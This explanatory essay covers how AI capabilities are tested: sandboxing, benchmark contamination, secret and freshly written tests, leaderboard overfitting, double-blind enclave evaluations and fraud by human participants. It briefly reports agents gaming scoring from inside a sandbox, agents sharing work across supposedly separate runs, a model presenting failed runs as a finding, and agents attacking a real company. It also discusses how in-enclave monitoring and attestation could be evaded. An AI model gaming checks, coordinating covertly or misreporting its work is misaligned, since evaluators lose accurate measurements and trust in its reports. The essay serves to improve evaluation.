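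A tester who needs a more realistic result could run every task offline first, then repeat only the most informative ones with internet access and a person watching. This would limit the risk to outsiders and the staff time needed. Until someone has done those online runs, it would be safer to treat an offline score in a dangerous-capability test as a minimum, and to set the threshold for stronger safeguards somewhat lower to account for the agent's lack of internet access.

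### Problems inside the sandbox

A model tested offline can still recall answers it learned in training, so the tester needs questions that the model has not seen.

An isolated agent can still fool the scoring from inside the sandbox, as o4-mini did. CAISI recommends protecting the files used in scoring and adding checks that agents cannot see. For example, if the visible test checks that a program turns 2 into 4, a hidden one might check what it does with 7. An agent that had just written "4" into its code would fail the hidden test. Testers should also remove old versions of the code and any other files that give the solution away.

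The OpenAI and AISI incidents exposed another weakness, which is that agents in separate runs can share their work. OpenAI's agents left messages for each other on the internal package service, even though most were supposed to be working alone. A tester who assumes that each run is a separate attempt would then overestimate what one agent can do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent working alone solves a task 10% of the time. If ten agents try it independently and share any solution they find, the chance that all ten end up with the answer is:

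1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

The score would suggest that a single agent succeeds about two thirds of the time. This could happen even in a sandbox with no internet access if all the runs can write to the same storage, so testers have to isolate the runs from each other and delete whatever an agent leaves behind before the next run starts.

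## How do secret and newly written tests keep their value?

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped relying on it 18 months later. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or by the test.

There was probably little left to measure. By the count in OpenAI's audit, about 82 problems were faulty, and OpenAI considers these extremely difficult or impossible even for the best model or human. A perfect programmer who had never seen the answers would therefore score roughly:

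(500 − 82) / 500 ≈ 84%

The best model was already about three points from that limit. To score much higher, a model would have to pass faulty problems, which is far easier if it remembers the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible, and these alone are worth about six points.

OpenAI had GPT-5 question models from three developers about each problem over 15 turns to find out what the models had memorized. Given only a problem's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited details of the problem's text and fix. OpenAI picked strong examples, so they don't show how much of the test each model had memorized.

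A public test can lose its value this way even if nobody means to cheat. People discuss the problems, copy them to other sites and post solutions, and developers collect training text from all of these places. OpenAI recommends that testers password-protect their files and add a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the test and remove it from their training data. Both measures depend on cooperation, and a canary string can't help developers find a copy that leaves it out.

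A more reliable approach is to use questions the model can't have seen. Testers can keep the questions secret, write them after the model's training, or ask about things nobody knows yet.

### Questions that stay secret

For ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 version of its ARC-AGI puzzle test, the non-profit ARC Prize published one set of puzzles for practice and held back two sets of 120 each. It uses the "semi-private" set to test commercial models over the internet, and the private set for a contest in which entrants submit programs that run offline. ARC Prize keeps the two sets separate because a question is no longer fully secret once a tester has sent it to a company's servers.

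A test can also be secret from the public but not from the company whose model is being tested. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a set of very hard unpublished mathematics problems. The next month, OpenAI announced a record score on it. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, and conceded that it should have been more open about the arrangement.

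The dispute did not establish that OpenAI had misused the problems. Epoch's remedy was to hold back the solutions to about 50 of them. If a model did much better on the other problems than on these, its developer's access might be the reason. But 50 questions can reveal only a large advantage. For a model with accuracy p on n questions, the 95% margin of error is about:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

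At 60% accuracy, the margin of error is about 14 points with 50 questions and about 4 points with 500. If a developer's access to the test raised its model's score by ten points, a comparison with 50 held-out problems would usually fail to detect the gain. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions, which is expensive when professional mathematicians have to write them.

Secrecy also can't stop a test from becoming too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath's original problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later ARC Prize test in which models must explore unfamiliar environments. Even if every question is still secret, these tests can no longer show whether the next model is better.

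### Questions written after training

Mathematics and programming contests regularly supply new questions. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark from 2024, records when each contest problem appeared, so testers can compare a model's results on older and newer problems. DeepSeek's coding models of the time did much worse on LiveCodeBench problems that one contest site had published since September 2023, which suggested that the models had trained on the earlier ones.

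A single contest is a very small test. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination has 15 questions, so a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. School contests are also too easy for a model that gets 98% on research-level problems.

Testers can write fresh questions, as researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology and the company Xiaohongshu did for search agents. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports that they first tested models on BrowseComp without search tools, and MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions, apparently from memory. When the researchers gave the models a search tool but removed every document that supported the right answer, its score fell to 8.0%. It had known many of the answers but abandoned them when its searches did not confirm them.

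The researchers' own test, LiveBrowseComp, has 335 questions. Each depends on at least one fact from the 90 days before the question was written, taken from sources such as film databases and earthquake catalogues. The researchers left out famous events because models would be more likely to know about them. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With tools, the models scored about 25 to 40 points lower than they did on BrowseComp.

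People needed about the same time for both tests and solved a similar number of questions, so harder questions probably don't explain that drop. DeepSeek v3.2 also went from the bottom of the open models on BrowseComp to the top on LiveBrowseComp, so a company that chose a search agent by its BrowseComp score might have picked one that relied mainly on memorized information.

A newly written test loses its value once developers train new models on data from after its publication. LiveBrowseComp therefore needs new questions for each generation of models, which people have to write and check. New questions may also be harder or easier than the old ones, so scores from different editions are hard to compare. A tester can partly correct for this by giving both editions to the same old model. If the model scores 50% on the first and 45% on the second, the second is probably about five points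 harder, at least for similar models.

### Questions that nobody can answer yet

Nobody can leak or look up the answer to a question about the future, so an agent can have full internet access during a forecasting test. *FutureEval* describes a set of such tests run by the prediction site Metaculus, including tournaments in which developers' bots compete for $175,000 in prizes a year. The main tournament repeats every four months and a smaller one every two weeks.

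*FutureEval Spring Results* reports that 173 bots answered 297 forecasting questions in spring 2026, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the questions, and Metaculus compared the professionals as a team with a team of the top ten bots.

By summer, the two teams were almost level. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's score against the professionals in each season, where zero would be a tie:

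| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The scale is logarithmic, so a 20-point lead means giving about 22% more probability to what happened, and a 0.26-point lead about 0.3% more.

The near tie doesn't prove that the teams were equally good. Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, meaning that a gap at least that large would appear about 94% of the time if the teams were equally accurate. This implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the 95% interval is roughly:

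0.26 ± 1.96 × 3.2 ≈ −6 to +6.5

The professionals could have been 6.5 points better than the bots or 6 points worse. Either way, the gap had shrunk a lot since the second quarter of 2025.

The result also applies only to the best bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. If Metaculus picks the top ten bots partly by their results on the same questions, luck will also raise their score slightly.

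In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar conclusion from a different test. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. However, those in ForecastBench made their forecasts in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for differences in question difficulty.

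*The copier line*, a critique of ForecastBench, also points out that a bot could get a respectable score by copying market prices. On some questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. Of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark, 442 did worse than that price and none demonstrably beat it. The price is a form of outside help, even though no answer exists yet. A tester could prevent this copying by choosing questions that have no market.

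Forecasting tests are also slow. A developer that wants to release a model next week can't wait four months for a tournament to end. The developer would also learn little about the model's hacking ability from how well the model forecasts Tesla's deliveries.

Testers can use unsolved research problems without waiting for events to happen. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* discusses FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark of unsolved mathematics problems. A model can't have memorised a solution unless someone published one that the testers overlooked. But testers learn little when a model fails, because the problem may be too hard for anyone, and when a model succeeds, they can't reuse the problem once the solution is public.

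### How a secret test wears out

Testing a hosted model means sending it the questions, which the developer's servers can log, so a single run can expose the whole test. The tester can ask the developer to delete the logs but can't easily check that it has. Cryptography or special hardware might be able to hide the questions from the developer. The logs don't contain the official answers, which gives very hard problems some protection, but the developer's staff or a stronger model could work out the answers to easier ones.

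Scores leak information as well, even if the developer never sees a question. Suppose a company makes 20 versions of a model, all with a true accuracy of 60%, tests each on the same 500 secret questions and reports the best result. Luck gives each score a standard deviation of:

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) ≈ 2.2 points

The highest of 20 independent scores averages about 1.87 standard deviations above the true value, so the company gains about 4 points without improving anything. On a 50-question test, it would gain about 13 points.

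Versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions, so choosing the highest-scoring version gains less from luck. If their errors had a correlation of 0.75, the gain on 500 questions would be half as large as with independent errors, about 2 points. That could still decide which model ranks first when the leading models are close.

A competitor who uses each score to plan the next attempt can do much more damage. In an invented contest, competitors have 500 yes-or-no questions but not the answers. A team with no skill submits 200 sets of random guesses. It keeps the 100 or so that scored above 50%, then answers each question with the majority vote of those sets. Each of those sets is right slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. The final entry would score about 64% on the leaderboard, but on new questions the same method would be right half the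 time.

AI developers usually can't submit guesses like this, because they don't have the questions. But they can keep the changes to a model that happened to raise its score on the secret test and drop the rest, which exploits the same weakness more slowly.

Repeatedly reporting scores from the same secret test creates a risk of overfitting, where entries suit the test's particular questions better than the skill it is meant to measure. According to ARC Prize's technical report on its 2024 contest, four contests had reported about 10,000 scores from the same 100 private puzzles in the first ARC-AGI test. The organisers recognised the risk, and ARC-AGI-2 used new puzzles.

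Replacing questions that have lost their value through use is the simplest remedy, but it requires a supply of unused ones. A tester with 500 questions could divide them into five sets and use one each year. The test would last longer, but its scores would be less precise. At 60% accuracy, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points with 100 questions, compared with about 4 with all 500.

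### Giving away less with each score

Organisers can also make a secret set last longer by controlling what they report. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, proposed a method called Thresholdout. It needs a practice set that competitors can use freely and a secret set of the same kind of questions. For AI models, it could work like this:

1. A developer submits a model, and the organiser's program works out its scores on both sets.
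2. If the scores differ by less than a threshold, the program returns the practice score. It adds random noise to the comparison so that developers can't find the exact cut-off.
3. If the scores differ by more, the program returns the secret score with a little noise and takes one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, the organiser retires the secret set.

In step 2, the developer learns only that its practice score was about right. The secret score comes out only when the practice score is misleading, which is when the developer needs it. Dwork and colleagues proved that the number of secret questions needed to keep the answers accurate grows roughly in proportion to:

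√B × log(m) / τ²

Here, m is the total number of submissions, B is the budget and τ is the largest error the organiser will accept. The formula leaves out a constant and a smaller logarithmic term. Going from a thousand submissions to a million doubles the number of questions, and so does quadrupling the budget. Halving the acceptable error quadruples the number of questions.

They also demonstrated the problem on random data, where no method could truly do better than 50%. When they reused an ordinary secret set to choose among variables, their classifier scored above 60% on it. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%.

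Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler method for leaderboards, which needs no practice set. The organiser first chooses a step size, such as 2 points, and then treats each team's submissions as follows:

1. Score the first submission on the secret questions, round the result to the nearest multiple of the step and publish it.
2. Score each later submission and compare it with the team's published score.
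3. If the new score is higher by more than the step, round it and publish it. Otherwise, show the old score again.

With a step of 2 points, five invented submissions would give these results:

| Submission | Secret score | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.4 | 60 |
| 2 | 61.2 | 60 |
| 3 | 62.6 | 62 |
| 4 | 59.0 | 62 |
| 5 | 63.8 | 62 |

After the second submission, the team can't tell whether its change helped slightly or did harm. The published score can rise at most 50 times between 0 and 100, however many entries the team sends. The random guessers would learn very little, because most of their sets of guesses score within a few points of 50%.

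Blum and Hardt proved that, with a well-chosen step, the published score stays close to the true accuracy of the team's best submission so far. With n questions and k submissions, the error is at most in the order of:

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

The guarantee barely weakens as submissions increase. If the missing constant were 1, the error bound for 500 questions would be about 26 points after 20 submissions and 32 after 20,000. But a bound of 26 points is too loose for comparing models. Lowering it to 5 points after 20 submissions would take about 120,000 questions, far more than testers could write by hand.

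These are worst-case limits, and the Ladder can do much better in practice. Blum and Hardt report that it withstood realistic attacks and worked well on real submissions to a machine learning competition on Kaggle. It is still worth using for a test of a few hundred questions, but the organiser can't rely on the proof.

The method also assumes that each team has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) showed that with M accounts, a test needs roughly M/ε³ questions to keep the error within ε, ignoring constants and logarithmic terms. For an error of 10 percentage points, that is about 1,000 questions per account. A company that entered 27 private versions as separate teams, as Meta in effect did on Chatbot Arena, would raise the number needed to about 27,000.

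Many organisers round the scores and limit how often teams can submit. Blum and Hardt call such rules "poorly understood heuristics", but the rules are easy to apply and do reduce what each team can learn about the test. Kaggle also decides its final rankings on a separate set of questions and reports nothing from it until the contest ends. This works for a contest with a closing date, but AI developers release models all year and want a score for each one.

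### Epoch's own work as a test

An organisation can write a small private test from its own work, as Epoch AI has done. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes picking tasks that people do regularly, seeing how well AI does them and repeating the exercise as models improve. Epoch later expanded this into a set of tasks that includes designing graphics and planning research projects.

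*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports results for six models, whose work Epoch graded by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

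Work can meet most of the items on a marking scheme and still not be good enough to accept unchanged. In the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met an average of 65% of the items. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work if a person had submitted it.

Hand grading also finds mistakes that an automatic check could easily miss. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A program that checked only whether the experiment ran and produced a finding might have given it full marks.

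Several things could explain why two models tie on the index but not on Epoch's work. Developers may have trained towards the public benchmarks, or Epoch's tasks may need more judgement than most benchmarks do. Chance may also have played a part, because the test is small. It had 11 tasks in October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Suppose that the November test had as many, and that the gap between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. The 95% margin on the average gap would be:

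2.23 × 25 / √11 ≈ 17 points

The multiplier is 2.23 instead of 1.96 because a sample of so few tasks gives a poor estimate of the spread. With these assumptions, the gap would be at the edge of what chance could produce. The result that no model met the standard on any task is much less sensitive to chance, because it doesn't depend on a small difference between averages.

Epoch has not said how much the test costs, but Hong and colleagues say it takes more work than most standard benchmarks. Testing six models on 11 tasks produces 66 pieces of work. If each took two hours to mark, one person would need 132 hours, or more than three working weeks, plus the time to write the tasks. A second marker would double the marking hours. Automatic scoring of 500 coding problems uses computing power but almost no staff time.

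The markers may also be biased, because they are judging whether AI can replace them or their colleagues. Hiding which work came from a model would help, although Epoch's staff could probably often tell.

The results are directly useful to Epoch. It removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. A law firm or hospital would learn much less from Epoch's scores and would do better to write its own tasks.

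### Who checks a secret test?

A serious objection to secret tests is that outsiders can't check them for mistakes. Anyone can look up the SWE-bench Verified problem whose checks require a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem never mentions. If the benchmark had been secret, only its owners could have found such faults. If they had missed or ignored them, readers would have blamed the models for the failures.

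Mistakes are common enough to make this a concern. Epoch reviews other organisations' benchmarks, and in October 2026 Mantell and Stewart announced that it had graded one "Verified" and three "Flawed". It had too little information to judge four others. These eight are not a random sample, but they suggest that an outside reviewer often can't tell whether a benchmark is sound.

Owners can release a sample of the questions. If 10% of a test is faulty, a random sample of 20 questions will contain two faulty ones on average, but it will contain none with a probability of:

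0.9^20 ≈ 12%

A clean sample is therefore encouraging but not conclusive. It is much weaker evidence if the owner chose the questions, since anyone would be tempted to leave out the doubtful ones. An outsider should pick the sample at random, and the owner should then replace those questions in the secret set.

In an outside audit, the owner can show every question to a reviewer, who promises to keep them secret and publishes the error rate. As an example of what a review can produce, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* rates the benchmark of that name "Flawed", and Epoch runs only the 484 of its 500 problems that it has validated on its own systems. If the test is secret, readers would have to take the reviewer's word for the result, so it matters who pays for the audit. The FrontierMath dispute arose partly because contributors did not know who was funding the benchmark.

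Owners can also publish each set of questions when they retire it, so that outsiders can look for faults. By then it is too late to correct decisions that relied on the scores, but outsiders can learn how careful the authors were, which is useful evidence about the next set if the same people write it. Developers can train on the retired questions, so the authors need to write new kinds of problems rather than just change the numbers in the old ones.

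## Can a test stay secret from the developer while the model stays secret from the tester?

To test a leading model, either the tester has to reveal its questions to the developer or the developer has to hand over the model's weights, which can cost tens of millions of dollars or more to train.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem, meaning that each side needs something that the other wants to keep private. If P is what a party wants to hide and R is what it requires from the other side, the problem exists when neither of these overlaps is empty:

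P(developer) ∩ R(tester) and P(tester) ∩ R(developer)

They argue that earlier work concentrated on protecting developers and rarely considered testers. Testers may need secrecy not only to prevent contamination but also because questions about cyberattacks or weapons can contain dangerous information. They may also want to hide how they score answers, since a developer who knows the scoring rules can build a model to satisfy them.

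### Contracts, visits and borrowed weights

The usual solution is a contract in which the developer promises not to log the questions. Even an honest developer can break this promise by accident, for example if an engineer turns on logging to trace a fault and the questions later end up in training data.

Testers can also work on the developer's premises. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how METR's outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident and studied about 1,300 transcripts. The scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training. A visit lets outsiders see material the developer won't send them, but it does little to protect a secret test, because the test still runs on the developer's computers.

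A developer could instead lend the weights to a government body that has its own secure computers. This would protect the questions, but the developer would have to trust that body's security, and smaller testers probably wouldn't get the same access. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside tester that has received an unencrypted copy of a leading model's weights to protect a benchmark.

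### The August 2026 pilot

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind and four partners announced two tests in which, they said, neither side could see the other's secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the tests as the first of their kind on a proprietary, "frontier class" model. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which was not Google's most valuable secret. Google had released its stable version a year earlier as the fastest and cheapest model in the Gemini 2.5 family.

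One tester was AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. It used prompts that no model had ever processed, from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The other tester, the Singapore AI Safety Institute, used its own private prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, supplied PySyft, the program that coordinated the tests.

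### How an enclave works

The tests ran in a secure enclave, which Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* defines as a protected part of the processor and memory, isolated from the rest of the device. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops, so the company that owns the computer should be unable to read the enclave's contents.

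Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check which software the enclave is running. The system calculates a hash of the software, a short string that changes if anyone alters the program. It then signs a report containing the hash, using a key that can be traced back to secrets the manufacturer built into the chip. The tester sends a random number with each request so that nobody can reuse an old report. If the source code is public and always compiles to the same program, the tester can build a copy and check that its hash matches the one in the report.

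A genuine program could still send the questions to the developer, so both sides need to know what the code does. But the code that runs the model and the code that scores it may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues solve this by letting each side hide parts of its code if the hidden parts use only approved functions, such as basic arithmetic, that can't send data over a network.

The full procedure has six main steps:

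1. One party rents and starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
2. Both parties request the signed hash and check it.
3. If their code has to fit together, they can exchange dummy versions of the model and the test.
4. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model, and the tester uploads the prompts and any evaluation code.
5. Each party reviews the other's code, and a program checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions.
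6. Once both parties approve, the enclave runs the code and releases the results to whichever party they have agreed on. The parties then shut it down.

In AVERI's test, the enclave produced the model's answers, and AVERI's staff decrypted and graded them. By the participants' accounts, each side had access to the following:

| | Google | AVERI |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | No |
| Prompts | No | Yes |
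| Model's answers | No | Yes |
| Findings | Confidential report from AVERI | Yes |

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that Google also couldn't see the Singapore institute's prompts or the model's answers to them.

### Results and costs

The partners published the method but no safety score for Gemini. According to MINT Research, AVERI's report to Google contained qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. The pilot therefore shows that two organisations can run such a test, but the public cannot learn from it how safe the model is.

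Trask and colleagues did not report how long the tests took or what they cost. They put the extra computing at less than 5%, a figure from Nvidia's 2023 measurements of its H100 chip rather than from the pilot. At that rate, a ten-hour test would take less than half an hour longer.

An earlier trial measured the running time of a much smaller job. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes the trial, which OpenMined carried out in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and AISI. GPT-2, an open model that was already five years old, stood in for Anthropic's own model, and the test used five rows from a public biology dataset. The secure computation took just over a minute.

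Trask and colleagues say the main burden now is legal agreements and code review. Organisations that test together repeatedly could reuse an agreement, but they would have to review the code again whenever it changed. Brundage said AVERI took no payment for its work. It refuses cash from leading AI companies but accepts free use of their models, including Google DeepMind's.

### How far the testers had to trust Google

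The technical report doesn't fully support Isaac and colleagues' claim that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Some of Google's code went through neither inspection nor the check for approved functions, because running Gemini with only open-source components would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI knowingly accepted this.

Google also supplied the enclave's operating system. Its source code is public, but outsiders can't build an identical copy to compare, because the build process uses private signing keys. Google's services both signed and verified the attestation report.

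Google also owned the computers. An enclave is meant to be secure unless the cloud operator and the chip manufacturer work together to break it. Here the operator was the company that was not supposed to see the questions, so that protection is less reassuring than it would be with an operator that had no interest in the test. Google also wrote the unchecked code and vouched for the enclave's software, so it might have been able to read the prompts without the chip manufacturer's help.

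Nothing suggests that Google tried to cheat, and it had little to gain from a small test of an older model. The pilot protected the testers against accidents much better than a promise not to log would have, because their prompts never passed through Google's ordinary service in readable form. It protected them less well against a developer determined to cheat than against accidents.

Using another company's cloud, as the 2024 trial did with Microsoft's, would remove part of this problem. The developer would then have to put its weights on that company's computers, protected by the same technology it asks testers to trust. If it refused, testers would have good reason to doubt that their questions were safe on the developer's own cloud.

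### What the enclave can't show

An enclave protects questions only once the tester uploads them, so it can't show whether the developer had already seen them. The AILuminate prompts came from data providers bound by confidentiality agreements, which makes a leak unlikely. But MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 public practice prompts per language alongside 12,000 private ones. A developer could improve its score by training on the practice prompts, without seeing any of the private ones.

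Searching the training data might reveal earlier exposure of the test questions. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes a demonstration in which outsiders ran approved searches of a privately hosted dataset for information about three biological agents. A tester searching for its own secret questions would also have to hide the search terms from the developer, and a simple text search would miss reworded copies.

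Secrecy doesn't make a test valid, either. MLCommons warns that a good result on its benchmark doesn't mean a model is safe, only that the test found no critical weaknesses. Its prompts may also differ from what real users ask, because experts wrote them to be clear-cut and easy to assess. Repeatedly reporting scores on the same questions still makes a test less reliable, even when it runs in the enclave.

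The developer might also test one model and release another. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the developer has a commercial reason to do so if the version that performs best in an audit is less useful to customers. A model that refuses many requests, for example, might do well on a safety test but annoy people who use it for work.

In the pilot's procedure, attestation identifies the software, and the developer uploads the weights separately. The enclave could also calculate a hash of the weights and include it with the results. But users would need proof that the public service runs weights with the same hash, which would probably mean running that service in an enclave too. Even identical weights can behave differently with another system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its model. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* says of audits generally that changing the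 system prompt can change the risks.

### Could it work for agents?

The pilot used one Nvidia chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the model only had to answer prompts. The largest models need far more hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes:

1,000 / 80 = 12.5

It would need at least 13 such chips for the weights alone. Trask and colleagues plan to connect many chips through encrypted links, but have not yet demonstrated this with a leading model.

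Tools would be manageable if the whole test could run offline, because the tester could put the simulated computers and files inside the enclave. An agent that needs the internet is harder to accommodate because each search sends text outside. If the agent pastes part of a question into a search engine, it reveals that part, and an allowlist would only limit who sees it.

Long runs are also difficult because the enclave's keys disappear when it stops. A crash on the sixth day of a week-long test could destroy all the work so far. To prevent this, the software would need to send the parties copies of its progress at regular intervals, encrypted so that neither could read the other's material.

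Safety monitoring may be the hardest part. An enclave is designed to hide a program from outsiders but, unlike a sandbox, not to contain it. A developer that can't see the agent's actions can't tell whether the agent is attacking a real company, as agents did in the summer of 2026. A monitor inside the enclave could send out an alarm without details, but the people who received it would need some details to decide what to do.

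Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could stop a model that tried to change its weights or its sandbox, because the hash would no longer match and the enclave would shut down. But their system measures software as it loads, and they warn that someone with access could change the code after the enclave has reported its hash. Detecting later changes would take repeated checks. An agent could also attack an outside system without changing its own weights or sandbox.

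### Fixing faults the developer can't see

Developers often need details of a failure to fix it. Burges Salmon, a law firm, describes how findings from AISI and CAISI led Anthropic and OpenAI to improve their safeguards, in one case within a business day. If a tester reports only that a model sometimes gives dangerous advice, engineers have to guess which requests cause the problem. They also can't challenge an unfair question or a wrong grade. OpenAI was able to do this when it audited the public problems in SWE-bench Verified.

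The tester could show the developer the prompts that the model failed, but would then have to replace them. Suppose a model fails 50 of 1,000 prompts, and its developer trains it to handle those 50. The model could then score 100% on the same test and still fail 5% of new prompts. The tester could instead write new examples of each fault and keep the original prompts secret, but this would take more staff time.

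Readers outside the two organisations need information too. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department (ISED), advises evaluators to provide enough for people to understand and trust the results. AVERI could have published an overall score and a few sample prompts without exposing the rest of the prompts. From 2028, an Illinois law will require the largest AI developers to commission independent audits and publish summaries, so auditors who use enclaves will need to settle in advance what they can make public.

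Isaac and colleagues expect double-blind tests to matter most for cybersecurity and for government bodies. In those tests, even one sample prompt could reveal a weakness that the government wants to keep secret, and a new prompt showing the same fault might be just as sensitive. The tester may then have to choose between keeping the prompt secret and giving the developer enough detail to fix the model.

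## When do the people who test AI systems need supervision?

AI evaluation also depends on people, mainly in three roles. Red-teamers try to make a model fail. Other people do the same tasks as a model, and their scores serve as a human baseline. In uplift trials, volunteers attempt steps of a potentially dangerous task, some with an AI model and some without, so researchers can measure how much the model helps.

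Much of this work can happen remotely, where people can secretly use AI, lie about their qualifications, open several accounts or share answers. How much this matters depends on the role. If a red-teamer secretly uses a chatbot to find a flaw, the flaw is still real, and the organisers can confirm it by running the attack again. They can't check a person's baseline score this way, because the score doesn't show how they got it.

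Secret AI use does the most harm in the control group of an uplift trial, the volunteers who are supposed to work without AI. Suppose that 20% of people succeed at a task without AI and 40% with it, and that a third of the control group secretly use it. The control group's success rate would be:

(2/3 × 20%) + (1/3 × 40%) ≈ 27%

The measured benefit of AI would fall from 20 points to 13, and researchers would need more than twice as many volunteers to detect it. The model would also look safer than it is. Cheating in the control group can only hide some of the benefit, so a trial that finds a large benefit is still convincing, but a finding of no benefit is convincing only if the researchers know that the control group worked without AI.

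### How many remote participants use AI?

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, found early evidence that secret AI use was common. They paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to summarise text. They estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model, based on keystroke records and a program that recognises AI-written text. The share could be much lower for other tasks, because chatbots are good at summarising and workers who finish faster can earn more.

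AI can also replace the participant altogether. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an agent that answers surveys by itself. The agent evaded detection 99.8% of the time, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. This is a serious warning, but it doesn't show how many real survey responses come from agents.

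A later study by the survey company Prolific and academic researchers suggests that chatbots write few online survey responses. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text that a person had probably not written. On MTurk, about 16% of 400 responses did. The lead author thinks the flagged responses came from older scripted bots, because most were poor, while the chatbots that the researchers tried did better than people on nearly every measure.

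Prolific funded the study and made the detector. In a trial run, the detector correctly classified all 125 surveys that AI had completed and all 124 that people had completed. But even with no false alarms in 124 surveys, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about:

3 / 124 ≈ 2.4%

That is more than the share it flagged outside MTurk, so some or all of those responses may have come from people.

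Westwood objected that nobody can verify the result because Prolific has not given outside researchers access to the detector. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, make a similar complaint about Westwood's agent, whose code is not public, so outsiders can't fully check either side's evidence. Two of these five critics have worked for or advised Prolific, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply.

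Rothschild and colleagues distinguish between a person who gets help from a chatbot and an agent that completes a survey alone. Veselovsky and colleagues measured the first, while the Prolific study was mainly about the second, so the drop from at least a third to under 1% doesn't show that people have stopped using AI.

Some researchers ask participants whether they used outside tools. In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026), 120 people recruited through Prolific answered questions about a flight manual, using the manual and an AI assistant that the researchers provided. The researchers removed eight people who said afterwards that they had used other tools. Asking takes very little effort, but it identifies only the people who admit to using other tools.

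### False experts and shared answers

Fraud by people may be a bigger problem than bots. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a global industry in which people trade tips for getting into paid surveys, and buy and sell MTurk worker IDs. An account's good record therefore may not belong to the person using it now. One person with three accounts also counts as three participants, which makes a result look more precise than it is.

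False credentials can make AI look better than it is. Suppose that real experts score 70% on a test, but a fifth of the people in the expert baseline are impostors who score 30%. The baseline would be:

(0.8 × 70%) + (0.2 × 30%) = 62%

A model that scored 65% would then appear to beat the experts. Secret AI use usually has the opposite effect, because it raises the human score. Secret AI use could also distort METR's time horizons, which depend on how long human experts take. If an expert secretly used AI to finish an eight-hour task in four hours, METR would record it as a four-hour task and underestimate any model that completed it.

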